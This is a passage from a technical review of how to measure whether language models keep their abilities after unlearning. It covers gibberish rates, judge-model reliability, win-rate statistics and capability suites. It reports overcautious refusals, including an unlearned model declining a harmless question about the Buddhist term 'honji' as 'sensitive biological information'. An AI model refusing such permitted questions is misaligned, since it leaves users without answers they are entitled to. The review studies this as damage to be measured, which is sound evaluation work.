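In the paper's examples, $S$ is almost always in the hundreds or thousands, so $1/S$ hardly affects the linguistic score, which depends almost entirely on the sum of perplexity and Brunet's index.

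If a model repeats one word, $B$ equals the number of words. The "at" answer has $B = 128$, so its linguistic score is 0.02, compared with 0.16 for the original model's answer. This correction is weaker for shorter loops. With 20 repetitions and the same perplexity, the score would have been 0.12, which is higher than the 0.05 for ReLearn's coherent answer, whose perplexity is 46.74.

The score gave broadly sensible results for Llama-2-7B-chat on retain questions about private individuals. The original model scored 0.16, and the gradient-ascent models, most of which wrote very badly, scored between 0.02 and 0.07. The score worked much less well on Google's Gemma-2-2B. The table shows the Gemma results on retain questions, with GPT-4o's marks for fluency. The gradient-ascent and NPO models were both trained with a penalty for departing from the original model on retain data.

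| Method | Perplexity | Linguistic score | Retention rate | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.02 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 5.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 11.46 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 1.03 |
| NPO | over 10¹³ | 0.00 | 0.43 | 4.88 |
| ReLearn | 11.78 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 4.99 |

The linguistic score can be too high or too low. The gradient-ascent model scores nearly the same as ReLearn, although GPT-4o rated its answers almost unreadable. The NPO model scores zero, although GPT-4o rated its answers almost perfectly fluent. A few answers with extremely improbable tokens could explain NPO's score, because they can dominate an average perplexity. The median would be less sensitive to them. The retention rate does reveal the gradient-ascent model's failure, which is a good reason to report it alongside any measure of style.

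### Gibberish rates

A gibberish classifier is a model trained on examples of clean and nonsensical text. It needs no reference answer and can flag both fragments and loops. *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (Cai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a gibberish score, where higher means cleaner text, to test models that answer questions about pictures of people. On retain questions, a model trained to prefer "I don't know" scored 91.7%, while the gradient-ascent model scored 81.3%. But the "I don't know" model's ROUGE score on the same questions was only 5.7%, down from 49.7% before unlearning. Refusals are readable, so a model that refuses nearly everything can still pass a gibberish test. The paper gives no gibberish score for the model before unlearning, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall from 100% is damage.

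*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of gibberish answers to TOFU's forget questions. Its method, DareU, uses reinforcement learning to make a model's answers hard to trace back to the forgotten data. The table also includes ROUGE-L recall on the retain questions.

| Method | Gibberish on forget questions (%) | ROUGE-L on retain questions |
|---|---|---|
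| Original | 0 | 0.90 |
| Gradient ascent | 100 | 0.00 |
| SCRUB | 45.3 | 0.30 |
| NPO | 23.6 | 0.32 |
| DareU | 4.1 | 0.80 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 0.60 |
| DPO towards "I don't know" | 0 | 0.80 |

The gibberish rate on forget questions is a poor guide to damage elsewhere, as in Peleg and colleagues' experiments. GradDiff produced no gibberish on forget questions but lost a third of its ROUGE-L score on retain questions, while DareU produced some gibberish and lost much less of its score.

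The gibberish rate also depends on how gibberish is defined. Lu and colleagues show four kinds: one token repeated endlessly, disconnected fragments, repeated sentences and repeated phrases. Their example of repeated phrases is a list of similar book titles, which many readers would call clumsy rather than meaningless. The appendix that gives the rates doesn't explain how the team decided which answers to count, so the rates are more reliable for comparing methods within the paper than for comparing results across papers.

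### Which prompts each measure covered

A measure of text quality can only show that a model kept its ability to write if the tester applies it outside the forget set. The papers that proposed or popularised these measures differ on this point:

| Measure | Retain or general prompts | Forget prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Yes | No |
| Cosine similarity and entailment score (Yuan) | Yes | Yes |
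| Entailment score (Fan) | No | Yes |
| Repetition score | Yes | No |
| Retention rate | Yes | No |
| Linguistic score | Yes | Yes |
| Reverse perplexity | No | Yes |
| Gibberish rate for DareU | No | Yes |
| Gibberish score for image models | Yes | Yes |

Yuan and colleagues leave token entropy out of their forgetting score because it doesn't involve the true answer. On the retain set, they take the harmonic mean of all their measures, which is close to zero if any one of them is. The DPO model that scored 72.5% on GSM8K got 0.00 on this combined measure for questions about people it should have remembered. They attribute this to excessive refusals, a cause that can't be identified from the combined score alone.

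Newer papers still differ in what they measure. *Decouple to Forget* (2026) reports the retention rate and the linguistic score alongside ROUGE-L and perplexity. *GRACE* (2026), a paper on selecting data for unlearning that is unrelated to the editing method of the same name, measures retained ability with ROUGE-L recall, the probability of the reference answer and cosine similarity. The looping answer about Mercury would get a perfect recall score. The probability of the reference answer is computed with teacher forcing, so only cosine similarity could detect the loop.

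## How far can a judge model be trusted to mark unlearned models?

A judge model can in principle accept the paraphrase about Mercury, reject the claim about Venus and flag the loop, which no single automatic measure could do. There is good evidence that judge models can check a short answer against a reference and recognise gibberish. The evidence that they can pick the better of two readable answers, which win rates depend on, is much weaker.

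### What the judge has to decide

| Design | What the judge sees | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Question, reference answer, model's answer | Yes or no |
| Quality mark, as in MT-Bench | Prompt, model's answer | A mark from 1 to 10 |
| Preference | Prompt, answers from both the unlearned and the original model | Win, loss or tie |
| Six aspects | Question, model's answer | Three marks from 0 to 10 |

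Singh and colleagues use Gemini-2.5-Flash to judge correctness. It checks whether an answer contains every key item in the reference, especially names, dates and numbers. A refusal that still reveals the name counts as correct. Accuracy is the share of answers marked "yes", so it measures content, not writing quality. If the correct answer is "Mercury", then "Mercury" followed by junk could count as correct, and a 50-token limit on answers cuts off most of any repetitive loop.

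A "no" from the judge can also mean either a wrong answer or a refusal. Singh and colleagues separately counted how often JensUn's model refused LPF's retain questions, which it should have answered. The model refused or repeated fragments of a refusal in 4.2% of 4,000 answers. The rate was 0.5% on space missions and 9.0% on subjects close to the Cod Wars.

For preferences, the same team uses AlpacaEval prompts. The judge gives both answers a mark from 1 to 10, based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and the higher mark wins. With $W$ wins, $L$ losses and $T$ ties for the unlearned model,

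$$\text{win rate} = \frac{W + 0.5\,T}{W+L+T} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{W-L}{2(W+L+T)}$$

The second form shows that the win rate depends on wins minus losses. A model that ties on all 100 prompts has a win rate of 0.5, and so does one that wins 50 and loses 50, although the second model's answers may have changed far more. The formula also leaves out how much better the winning answer was, so losing by 8 to 9 counts as much as losing by 1 to 9.

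Liao and colleagues have their judge mark several qualities separately. On forget questions, it marks how little the answer discusses the topic, how clearly it refuses and whether it suggests something else. On retain questions, it marks readability, specificity and logic. The next table shows the three retain marks and their simple mean on MMLU questions after the removal of WMDP's biology material. TRU (targeted reasoning unlearning), the team's own method, trains the model to reason about whether a question is off limits before it answers.

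| Model | Readability | Specificity | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.53 | 3.45 | 3.64 | 4.21 |
| TRU | 7.13 | 2.56 | 2.88 | 4.19 |
| TRU without the reasoning | 7.53 | 0.15 | 0.93 | 2.87 |
| RMU | 7.15 | 6.42 | 5.86 | 6.48 |

TRU's average is almost the same as the original model's only because better readability offset drops of about a quarter in specificity and a fifth in logic. The version without reasoning refuses harmless questions. Asked what the term *honji* means in Tendai Buddhism, it declined, saying the text "contains sensitive biological information about pathogens". The refusal scores well for readability because it is well written, but badly for specificity. A single quality mark would not show whether readability or specificity had changed.

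### Marking against a reference answer

Singh and colleagues checked their correctness judge on 360 answers to LPF's forget questions. Six people saw the question, the reference, the model's answer and the judge's verdict, and decided whether the verdict was right. The judge's verdicts matched the human judgments almost perfectly, while ROUGE-L scores matched them poorly. All six people agreed on 96.7% of the answers, which shows that people can do the task consistently.

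The study was not blind, however. People saw the judge's verdict before making up their minds, which may have inclined them to accept it, and ROUGE-L had no such advantage. The study also covered only forget questions, where many answers from unlearned models are refusals or gibberish and therefore easy to mark.

Changing the judge made little difference. When Singh and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash with a newer Gemini model, the original model's forget accuracy rose from 76% to 77% and RMU's from 12% to 13%. Two models from the same family may make the same mistakes, so using a judge from another developer would have been a stronger test.

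Peleg and colleagues take the study to show that judges can mark forget and retain questions. But their own judge is a different model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and the study did not include retain questions. Marking a one-to-four-word answer against a reference is fairly easy, so their retain scores are probably sound, but checking a sample of retain answers would have shown whether they are.

A new study covered two other tasks, with 14 participants. In one task, participants decided whether an answer to a forget question was gibberish. The judge's labels differed from theirs on only 4 of 278 answers. The participants had instructions to ignore correctness, so this result supports using a judge to count unreadable answers, but not to find false ones.

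### Choosing between two answers

The other task in that study was much harder. Participants saw a prompt with two anonymous answers in random order, one from the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and one from an unlearned version. They chose the better answer or said the two were about the same. Most pairs were judged by three people each, and all three agreed on only 54.1% of these pairs. All 14 participants judged another three pairs and did not all agree on any of them.

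The judge gave the unlearned models an average win rate of 47.3%, compared with 44.1% from the participants. Its errors also varied by model, so they could affect the ranking. It was too harsh on JensUn++, too lenient on PDU and about right on JensUn. In the main results for Llama, the judge put JensUn++ only one point ahead of PDU, so people might have seen a wider gap. The error therefore disadvantaged the team's own method, JensUn++.

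The order of the answers also affected the verdict. Peleg and colleagues had the judge compare each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. In one run of 100 prompts, the answer shown second won 21.5% of the comparisons and the answer shown first won 16.5%, leaving about 62% as ties. Among pairs that did not tie both times, the two verdicts conflicted in 55.3% of cases.

Because of this, they award a win only if the judge picks the same answer in both orders. The published percentages imply that only about a fifth of the prompts had a winner under this rule. The rule removes many arbitrary wins and losses, but it also pulls the win rate towards 0.5, because small real differences that the judge detects in only one order no longer count. Win rates calculated with and without the rule are therefore not directly comparable.

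### What a judge may reward by mistake

Judge models tend to favour longer answers, and an instruction to reward "level of details", as in Singh and colleagues' prompt, strengthens this preference. Unlearning can make a model's answers shorter. The questions in LPF and SUITE can be answered in a few words, and Peleg and colleagues also put up to two short question-and-answer pairs before the training questions to encourage brevity. If the model then answers ordinary prompts briefly too, its win rate may fall even though its answers are still correct.

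Whether the brevity is damage depends on the prompt. "The Shining." is a failed summary, but a one-line answer to a simple factual question may be better than the original model's three paragraphs. A tester can compare the lengths of the two models' answers and check whether the unlearned model loses mostly when its answer is shorter.

In a preference test, a polite refusal of a harmless prompt will usually lose to a helpful answer, and so will gibberish. A developer can tell from a low win rate that something is wrong, but not whether the model refuses too often or writes broken text. To find out, the developer could read the lost comparisons or have a judge model sort them into refusals, gibberish, false answers and answers that are merely weaker.

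Fluent falsehoods are the hardest errors to catch, because neither the preference prompt nor Liao and colleagues' six-aspect prompts supply a reference answer, so the judge must detect errors using what it learned in training. Liao and colleagues present TRU's answer to a question about when the Great Depression began as an example of retained ability. The answer gives the right year, 1929, but adds that "the effects were felt much earlier", which is false and makes little sense. A capable judge may detect that error, but it is less likely to detect a wrong date in a niche field. It is therefore important to give the judge a reference answer wherever a question has one.

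A judge might also favour text that resembles its own. This was a particular risk for TRU, because DeepSeek's reasoning model both wrote TRU's training examples and marked the results. Liao and colleagues therefore tried other models in both roles on TOFU. The table shows results for two of the three models that wrote examples, with each score averaged over three aspects.

| Model that wrote the examples | Forget score, DeepSeek judge | Forget score, Qwen judge | Retain score, DeepSeek judge | Retain score, Qwen judge |
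|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 5.90 | 5.46 | 5.47 | 5.21 |
| Qwen | 6.32 | 5.85 | 5.40 | 5.18 |

Both judges gave the Qwen-trained version a forget score about 0.4 higher than the other version's, and gave the two nearly equal retain scores. Neither judge noticeably favoured the version trained on that judge's own writing. The Qwen judge was stricter throughout. The test included only versions of TRU, so it can't show whether a judge favours TRU's long, courteous refusals over the answers of rival methods.

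### How many prompts a win rate needs

Even an unbiased judge gives an uncertain win rate if the set of prompts is small. If $n$ is the number of prompts and $d$ is the share that produce a winner, then near parity the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{4n}} = 0.98\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Ties reduce the margin because each one contributes exactly 0.5. In the next table, the middle column assumes no ties and the last assumes ties on 80% of prompts, roughly the rate that Peleg and colleagues' stricter rule seems to produce.

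| Prompts | Margin, no ties | Margin, 80% ties |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.098 | 0.044 |
| 300 | 0.057 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| 2,400 | 0.020 | 0.009 |

Peleg and colleagues report win rates on Llama of 47.4% for GradDiff and 48.5% for JensUn++, based on 100 prompts. This 1.1-point gap is far too small to rank the methods under either assumption. Using the same prompts for both methods allows a more precise comparison of individual results, but the precision would have to improve greatly for such a small gap to be meaningful.

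Without ties, a tester needs about 2,400 prompts to distinguish an observed win rate of 0.48 from 0.50. Even with that many, the test would detect a model whose true win rate is 0.48 only about half the time. Detecting it four times in five would take about 4,900 prompts, or about 980 if 80% of them end in ties. A difference of two points may not matter to users, though, and 100 prompts are plenty to identify a model with a win rate of 0.10.

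Singh and colleagues scored the same LPF models on both 300 and 100 prompts, and the differences show the noise. NPO's win rate was 0.27 on 300 prompts and 0.20 on 100, GradDiff's was 0.22 and 0.18, and JensUn's was 0.48 and 0.49. NPO led GradDiff by five percentage points on the larger set and two on the smaller one, but both were far behind JensUn each time.

Like the confidence interval for the entailment scores, these margins leave out differences between repeated unlearning runs. Using more prompts also won't correct a biased judge. If the judge is three points too lenient, an estimate from 10,000 prompts will be very precise but still off by about three points.

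### When the unlearned model beats the original

JensUn's win rate was 0.52 on RWKU with ten people to forget and 0.54 with twenty. Both results are within the no-ties margin of 0.5, so chance is the simplest explanation for each. But several other JensUn models scored between 0.51 and 0.53, so there may also be a small systematic effect.

Answer order could produce an effect of that size. If the tester always put the unlearned model's answer second, the slot preferences that Peleg and colleagues measured would give that model a win rate of 0.215 + 0.62/2 = 0.525 against an equally good model, instead of 0.5. Singh and colleagues' prompt tells the judge not to let the order affect its marks, but the order may affect them anyway. Alternatively, training on the retain set may have changed the model's style in a way that the judge happens to favor.

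An unlearned model can also have real losses despite a win rate above 50%. With the gentlest setting that Peleg and colleagues tried for GradDiff on Ministral, the win rate was 54.2%, but accuracy on the retain probes fell from 58.5% to 52.6%. The model still revealed 72% of the facts it was supposed to forget. Its conversation may have stayed this good partly because unlearning had changed the model so little.

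Quality marks can also rise implausibly. In Liao and colleagues' results, the original model scored 3.45 for specificity on MMLU questions. It scored 6.42 after RMU was used to remove biology material, and 3.57 after RMU was used to remove cybersecurity material instead. Removing biology material is very unlikely to have nearly doubled the model's ability to answer general questions. The original model may have lost marks for the form of its answers, which RMU happened to change. Someone should read the answers before treating such a rise as an improvement.

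### Describing the differences in words

A score measures only what the tester thought to ask about. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to describe how two models' answers differ, then tests whether the description holds for new answers.

The method sorts prompts into groups by topic and collects answers from both models. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes one description of the difference. Another language model then receives the description and a new answer, without a label showing which model wrote the answer, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits one model or the other. The description passes if these scores separate the two models better than chance. A statistical correction keeps the expected share of false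 discoveries at 5%.

To check the method, the team secretly instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas, and the method recovered the persona in every run. They then applied it to three real changes: unlearning, knowledge editing, and training on another model's written reasoning. The unlearned model was a version of Llama-2-7B trained to forget Harry Potter. The table gives the average number of descriptions that passed across three runs.

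| Prompts | Descriptions tested | Unlearning | Editing | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona (opinions and character traits) | 135 | 0 | 41 | 108 |
| BOLD (text to complete, mostly about people and groups) | 50 | 10 | 37 | 25 |
| TruthfulQA | 15 | 0.7 | 12.7 | 12.7 |

On BOLD, the unlearned model more often left blanks, listed options instead of completing the text, gave people the wrong roles, or wrote vague and invented accounts. The effect was mild. Given one answer from each model, the scores would rank them correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Pope and colleagues link the damage to the forget set, which was also about named characters, but they didn't test that explanation.

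The editing results show that single-token tests can miss damage to generated text. The edited model's probabilities of "Yes" and "No" on the Persona questions barely changed, but when it wrote freely, it often drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union. One of the edited facts concerned Albania's capital, Tirana.

Finding no validated differences on Persona doesn't show that the unlearned model was undamaged. The method tests for typical differences on the prompts it receives, so it can miss rare failures and damage that appears only with a trigger those prompts lack. A description that passes may also include some wrong claims, because it only has to help tell the models apart. The test covered one model with fairly mild damage, so the result is weak evidence about methods such as NPO. At about nine cents per description, all 200 would cost around $18, so this is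 a cheap way to find subjects that deserve proper probes.

### What a paper needs to report

Another team can repeat a judge's results only if the paper includes:

- the exact version of the judge and its settings, since a developer may change or withdraw a model offered under the same name;
- the full judging prompt, including any reference answer;
- the test prompts, and the chat template, sampling settings and length limit for both models;
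- how the tester ordered the answers, and what happened when the two orders gave conflicting verdicts;
- the number of wins, losses, ties and discarded comparisons, with a margin of error;
- the answers themselves, with the judge's verdict on each;
- a blind comparison with human verdicts, using the same judge on the same task.

Singh and colleagues discarded about 1.5% of the RWKU questions because the judge returned something other than yes or no, or because the request to it failed. That is too few to matter much. But if a judge fails mostly on gibberish, discarding those questions removes a damaged model's worst answers from the average, so papers should report the number of discards for each model.

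## What should a capability suite for unlearned models include?

Even a reliable judge can only score the answers it receives, so the choice of tasks determines which kinds of damage a tester can find. Researchers have assembled several suites for unlearned models, but none covers all the failures in the experiments above.

### What existing suites test

The RWKU and MUSE benchmarks include their own tests of retained ability. In 2025, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues released OpenUnlearning, a shared platform for running many methods and metrics, though Fan and colleagues note that it focuses mainly on TOFU. *LUME*, by Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, presents a benchmark built from invented stories, invented personal records and real biographies.

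Two papers that propose unlearning methods also use fairly broad suites. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studies whether forgetting carries over from one question format to another. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) introduces ATWU, which learns which tokens in a forget text contain the unwanted information and concentrates the forget loss on them.

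| Suite | General tests | Retain questions | Longer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU | General knowledge (MMLU), reasoning, truthfulness, factual recall | Written answers and filled-in blanks on related facts | Repetition only |
| MUSE | None | Written answers about retained texts | None |
| OpenUnlearning | Depends on the metrics chosen | Mainly TOFU's invented authors | Depends on the metrics chosen |
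| LUME | MMLU | Completed passages and written answers | None |
| Fan and colleagues | MMLU, MathQA, TruthfulQA, GSM8K, IFEval | None | Only what GSM8K and IFEval require |
| Ye and colleagues | MMLU, TruthfulQA, TriviaQA | Four question formats | AlpacaEval prompts |
| Yüce and colleagues | MMLU | Written answers to reworded questions, marked by a judge | Repetition and win rate on AlpacaEval |

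Five of the seven include MMLU, and none regularly tests code or multi-turn conversation. Yüce and colleagues largely follow the protocol of Singh and colleagues, who tested only single questions and left longer exchanges to future work.

Ye and colleagues' results are a good reason to ask about the same fact in several formats. They trained a model to refuse questions about famous people, then measured how far the probability of the correct answer had fallen. It fell by 58% for direct questions, 34% for filled-in blanks and only 5% for multiple choice. The model was meant to forget these questions, but if refusals spread to harmless ones in the same way, a multiple-choice test would show little of the loss.

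### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write many intermediate steps before answering. A test that ranks the options A to D immediately after "Answer:" skips those steps, so it tests little of what people use these models for. Longer chains of steps also allow more errors. If each token has a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, the share of answers that remain intact falls from 82% at 200 tokens to 14% at 2,000.

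Research on unlearning in reasoning models has so far paid much attention to information that unlearning leaves in the reasoning. *R-TOFU* compares training on the reasoning, the final answer or both, and scores each intermediate step. According to *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026), work from 2025 established that a model trained to forget only the answers can still reveal the information in its reasoning. The same paper warns that measurements of unlearning in reasoning models can be confounded. *GUARD* (2026) presents a method that covers both answers and reasoning.

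*Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) aims to remove knowledge from a model's reasoning while keeping its ability to reason. Its judge scores each chain of reasoning from 1 to 4. A chain gets 4 if it supports the correct answer, 3 if it correctly rules out a wrong option, and 2 if it adds relevant knowledge. Repetition, irrelevant content and unrelated reasoning get 1. On forget questions, a looping model would therefore get the same score as one that reasons fluently about something else. A capability suite needs to separate these cases, for example by counting chains that loop or never reach an answer.

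For a reasoning model, the suite should give the most weight to mathematics and code, tested with reasoning switched on and a length limit that the original model rarely reaches. The tester should grade the final answers and inspect the reasoning separately, because a model can reach a correct answer through broken text or write sensible steps and then fail to finish.

### How a competition used MMLU

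SemEval-2025 Task 4 was a public competition in unlearning, and its rules show what can happen when MMLU is the only test of general ability. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, report more than 100 submissions from 24 teams. Each team sent in code, which the organisers ran on private data from the LUME tasks. The final score was

$$\frac{T + A + M}{3}$$

where $T$ combines forgetting and retention on the task documents, $A$ measures how well the model hides which texts were in its training data, and $M$ is the MMLU score as a fraction.

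The organisers also used MMLU to decide which submissions using the seven-billion-parameter model could compete for the awards. The original model scored 49.4%, and they excluded any submission that scored below 37.1%, about three quarters of that. They wanted to keep out methods such as gradient ascent, which can get high forgetting scores by wrecking the model. But a model could lose half of its margin over guessing and still qualify.

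The rule did exclude one seriously damaged model. Without the threshold, the team SHA256 would have won with a final score of 0.711, ahead of the winner's 0.706, but its model scored only 27.5% on MMLU, barely better than guessing. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) suggests that the method overfitted the private dataset, which was about twice as large as the public one.

Above the threshold, teams had little reason to preserve more MMLU accuracy. Raising it from 37.1% to the original 49.4% would add 0.041 to the final score, whereas the winner gained 0.27 over the runner-up from $A$ alone. Most submissions clustered above the threshold, which Ramakrishna and colleagues interpret as a sign that teams deliberately stopped unlearning before MMLU fell too far. Some of those teams may instead have used mild methods, but the rule did reward stopping before that point.

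The next table shows the top five teams' results. The retain column is the average share of questions about the retained documents that each model answered correctly in writing.

| Team | MMLU (%) | Retain questions (%) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 44.3 | 86.4 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 47.1 | 67.4 | 0.487 |
| YNU | 43.6 | 97.4 | 0.470 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 48.5 | 42.5 | 0.376 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei | 48.1 | 41.7 | 0.326 |

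The two rankings are almost exact opposites. The model with the highest MMLU score answered fewer than half of the retain questions, and the one with the lowest answered nearly all of them. Five teams are too few to establish a general pattern. The organisers had also trained the original model to memorise these documents, so the answers may have been easier to lose than general knowledge. Still, a tester who saw only the MMLU scores would have picked the wrong model for answering questions about the documents.

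The two leading models also generated faulty text. Ramakrishna and colleagues mention a report that the winning model produced garbage tokens on certain prompts. In *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that their own second-placed system answered "6 6 6 6" when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. They wrote 50 common-knowledge questions using the question patterns of the forget set, and accuracy on these fell from 88% to 35%. They suspect the model had learned a shortcut, because one of the forget tasks contained many phone numbers and other strings of digits.

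The organisers also ran the competition on a one-billion-parameter model but set no MMLU threshold for it, because the original model already scored close to chance. The top five models all scored between 24% and 25%, so MMLU added about 0.08 to each final score and could not distinguish them. The retain questions penalised broken answers about the task documents, but the competition had no working test of what else the smaller models could do.

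### A proposed suite

The suite below combines tests that have already exposed damage with a few that seem sensible but have little direct evidence behind them.

| Part | Failure it catches | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU by option ranking, with option mass | Lost knowledge, or answer letters that have lost most of their probability | Evidence for MMLU; mainly judgement for option mass |
| The same questions answered in writing | Correct rankings that the model can't turn into answers, or the reverse | Judgement, with evidence from ordinary models |
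| Short factual questions without options | Refusals, lost facts and invented answers | Evidence |
| Instructions and general chat prompts | Irrelevant, incomplete or looping replies | Evidence |
| Multi-step mathematics | Answers that derail partway through | Evidence |
| Code | Small errors that break a whole program | Judgement |
| Long answers and multi-turn conversation | Loops that start late, and failures that carry over into later turns | Evidence for conversation; judgement for very long answers |
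| Probes near the forget set | Damage that needs a particular topic, word or phrasing | Evidence |
| Count of degenerate outputs in every written part | A minority of broken answers that an average hides | Evidence for the count; judgement for its exact limits |

Testers should run both the original and unlearned models on every part of the suite under the same conditions and compare their option mass on each question. A few hundred MMLU questions are enough for the written version. If the unlearned model's ranking score falls but its written answers stay about as accurate, it has probably lost more of its ability to handle the exam format than of its knowledge.

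The short factual questions should cover the retain set and unrelated subjects, in several wordings. A judge can mark the answers against reference answers, and the tester should then sort the errors into refusals, junk and false statements. IFEval is an easy test of instruction following to run, but nonsense can pass parts of it, so the suite also needs ordinary chat prompts on which a judge compares the two models.

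GSM8K is a reasonable choice for mathematics, unless the unlearning method trained the model on it. A program can mark the model's code by running it against a set of tests, which makes the marking strict and repeatable. Testing code is especially important after a developer has removed cybersecurity knowledge, because harmless programming tasks are then close to the forget set.

Tests of long answers should let the model decide when to stop, with a length limit generous enough to reveal loops that start late. In multi-turn tests, it is useful to ask about the forgotten topic first and something ordinary next. The experiments that put a forget question and a retain question in one prompt suggest that the second answer may suffer, but they did not test separate turns.

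The ZJUKLAB team's 50 questions are a good template for nearby probes if the tester has a small budget. The tester looks at how the forget questions are phrased and writes easy questions of the same form about other subjects. A fuller set would also vary the topic and individual words, and ask some questions both with and without the suspected trigger.

The weight of each part depends on what the model is for. A company releasing a chatbot should put most of its testing effort into conversation and nearby probes, while a study of lost knowledge can concentrate on factual questions. Someone who can add only one test to MMLU should probably generate a few hundred answers to a mix of prompts and read them, because a reader can notice failures that nobody planned to measure.

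### Why MMLU should stay

MMLU is cheap because it needs no judge, whereas Yüce and colleagues put the cost of a full judged evaluation at about $180 in fees. MMLU is also easier to repeat, since a tester with a saved copy of the unlearned model can run it again years later. Yüce and colleagues used one of OpenAI's hosted models as their judge, and these models do not always return the same output for the same input, even with a fixed seed and random sampling switched off.

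The test also works on base models, which would score lower on a chat test because they have not been trained to follow instructions. MMLU also covers more academic subjects than general chat prompts do, and it keeps new results comparable with old ones.

A capability suite should use multiple-choice scores to detect damage, not to rule it out. Yüce and colleagues flag a drop of more than two points as damage, but take a score at or above the original model's to mean only that the model kept this one aspect of its ability. MMLU scores did give a useful warning on LUME, where all four baseline methods lowered them considerably and three also reduced the model's scores on the task documents to zero at some point in training.

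A made-up example shows why a fall is more informative. Suppose that half of all candidate models write badly. Suppose also that MMLU stays level in 60% of the bad writers and 90% of the good ones. After a level score, the chance that a model writes badly is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.40$$

After a fall in the score, the same calculation gives an 80% probability of damage, whereas an unchanged score lowers the probability only from 50% to 40%. The true rates are unknown and will differ between methods, but a fall is stronger evidence than an unchanged score whenever many damaged models keep their score and few healthy ones lose it.

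If a model's MMLU score falls after unlearning, the model should also be tested on a version of the questions that requires written answers, since lost knowledge is only one possible cause of the fall. MMLU is of little use for a model that scored near 25% before unlearning, because that is chance level and the score can hardly fall further.

### Choosing the training settings

An experimenter usually trains many versions of a model with different learning rates and loss weights, then keeps the one that scores best, so the choice of score shapes the final model. If that score is MMLU, the experimenter may keep strengthening the unlearning as long as the model still ranks the answer letters correctly, even if the text it generates gets worse.

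Yüce and colleagues ran 50 trials per method in their first round on TOFU. Judging every trial would have cost about $9,000 per method, so they used a cheaper measure called extraction strength. A program feeds the model the start of a reference answer and finds the smallest number of opening tokens, $k^*$, after which greedy decoding reproduces the rest exactly. For an answer of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k^*}{T}$$

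They chose the settings with the largest gap between extraction strength on retain questions and on forget questions. This criterion uses the model's own output, but only on questions about TOFU's invented authors. For JensUn, the chosen settings produced models that wrote badly outside those questions. The table gives JensUn's results, with RMU in the last row for comparison. "Retain loss" is the relative fall in the judge's score on retain questions.

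| Model and method | Authors removed | MMLU before and after (%) | Retain loss (%) | Repetition score before and after | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, JensUn | 5% | 45.1, 45.4 | 97.3 | 559, 369 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, JensUn | 10% | 45.1, 45.1 | 15.3 | 559, 343 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JensUn | 10% | 66.6, 65.3 | 9.6 | 546, 236 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 10% | 66.6, 65.3 | 1.3 | 546, 540 | 0.51 |

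In the first row, the model lost nearly all of its retained answers while its MMLU score rose slightly. The team had tuned the settings for removing 10% of the authors and then reused them for 5%, which may explain why this run went so badly. JensUn's developers reported a win rate of 0.48 on LPF, with different settings, data and models. The new results show that each unlearned model needs its own test, whatever the method's reputation, but they don't show that JensUn always damages writing.

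The repetition score would have been an easy way to catch these failures during tuning, because it doesn't require a judge. An experimenter could generate answers to about 100 general prompts in each trial, reject settings that produce many loops or very short replies, and run judged tests only on the few versions that remain. This suggestion is a judgement, since none of these studies compared the procedure with alternatives. Extraction strength also needs to be checked against a judge. Two methods had almost the same gap on the smaller Llama model, 0.712 and 0.717, but their net forgetting scores after judging were 35.4 and 78.1.

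The prompts used for tuning should not appear in the final evaluation, because the experimenter may choose settings that happen to work on those prompts. Rival methods should also get the same number of tuning trials as the new one. Yüce and colleagues found that RMU, when carefully tuned, was highly competitive on TOFU, contrary to earlier reports.

### Comparing methods at equal utility

Even well-tuned methods are hard to compare when one removes more of the target knowledge and another preserves more ability. Singh and colleagues vary the weight of the retain loss and plot a curve for each method showing how much ability the model loses at each level of forgetting. Fan and colleagues draw similar curves for RMU, SimNPO and DPO. With SimNPO, stronger settings make the model forget more but also lose more ability.

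Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, propose a framework called "unlearning with control". It brings the models to roughly the same level of retained ability before comparing how much they have forgotten. If $\theta_0$ holds the original model's parameters and $\theta$ the unlearned model's, the tester mixes them:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\theta_0 + \alpha\theta$$

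The blended model is the original at $\alpha = 0$ and the fully unlearned one at $\alpha = 1$. The tester finds the largest $\alpha$ at which the model keeps a chosen share of the original extraction strength on retained data, then compares extraction strength on the forget set. In the team's tests, the scores changed fairly smoothly with $\alpha$, whereas changing the training settings had erratic effects and required a new training run each time.

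These are some results for Llama-2-7B after unlearning 5% of TOFU's authors:

| Method, after mixing | Extraction strength, retained data | Extraction strength, forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.78 | 0.70 |
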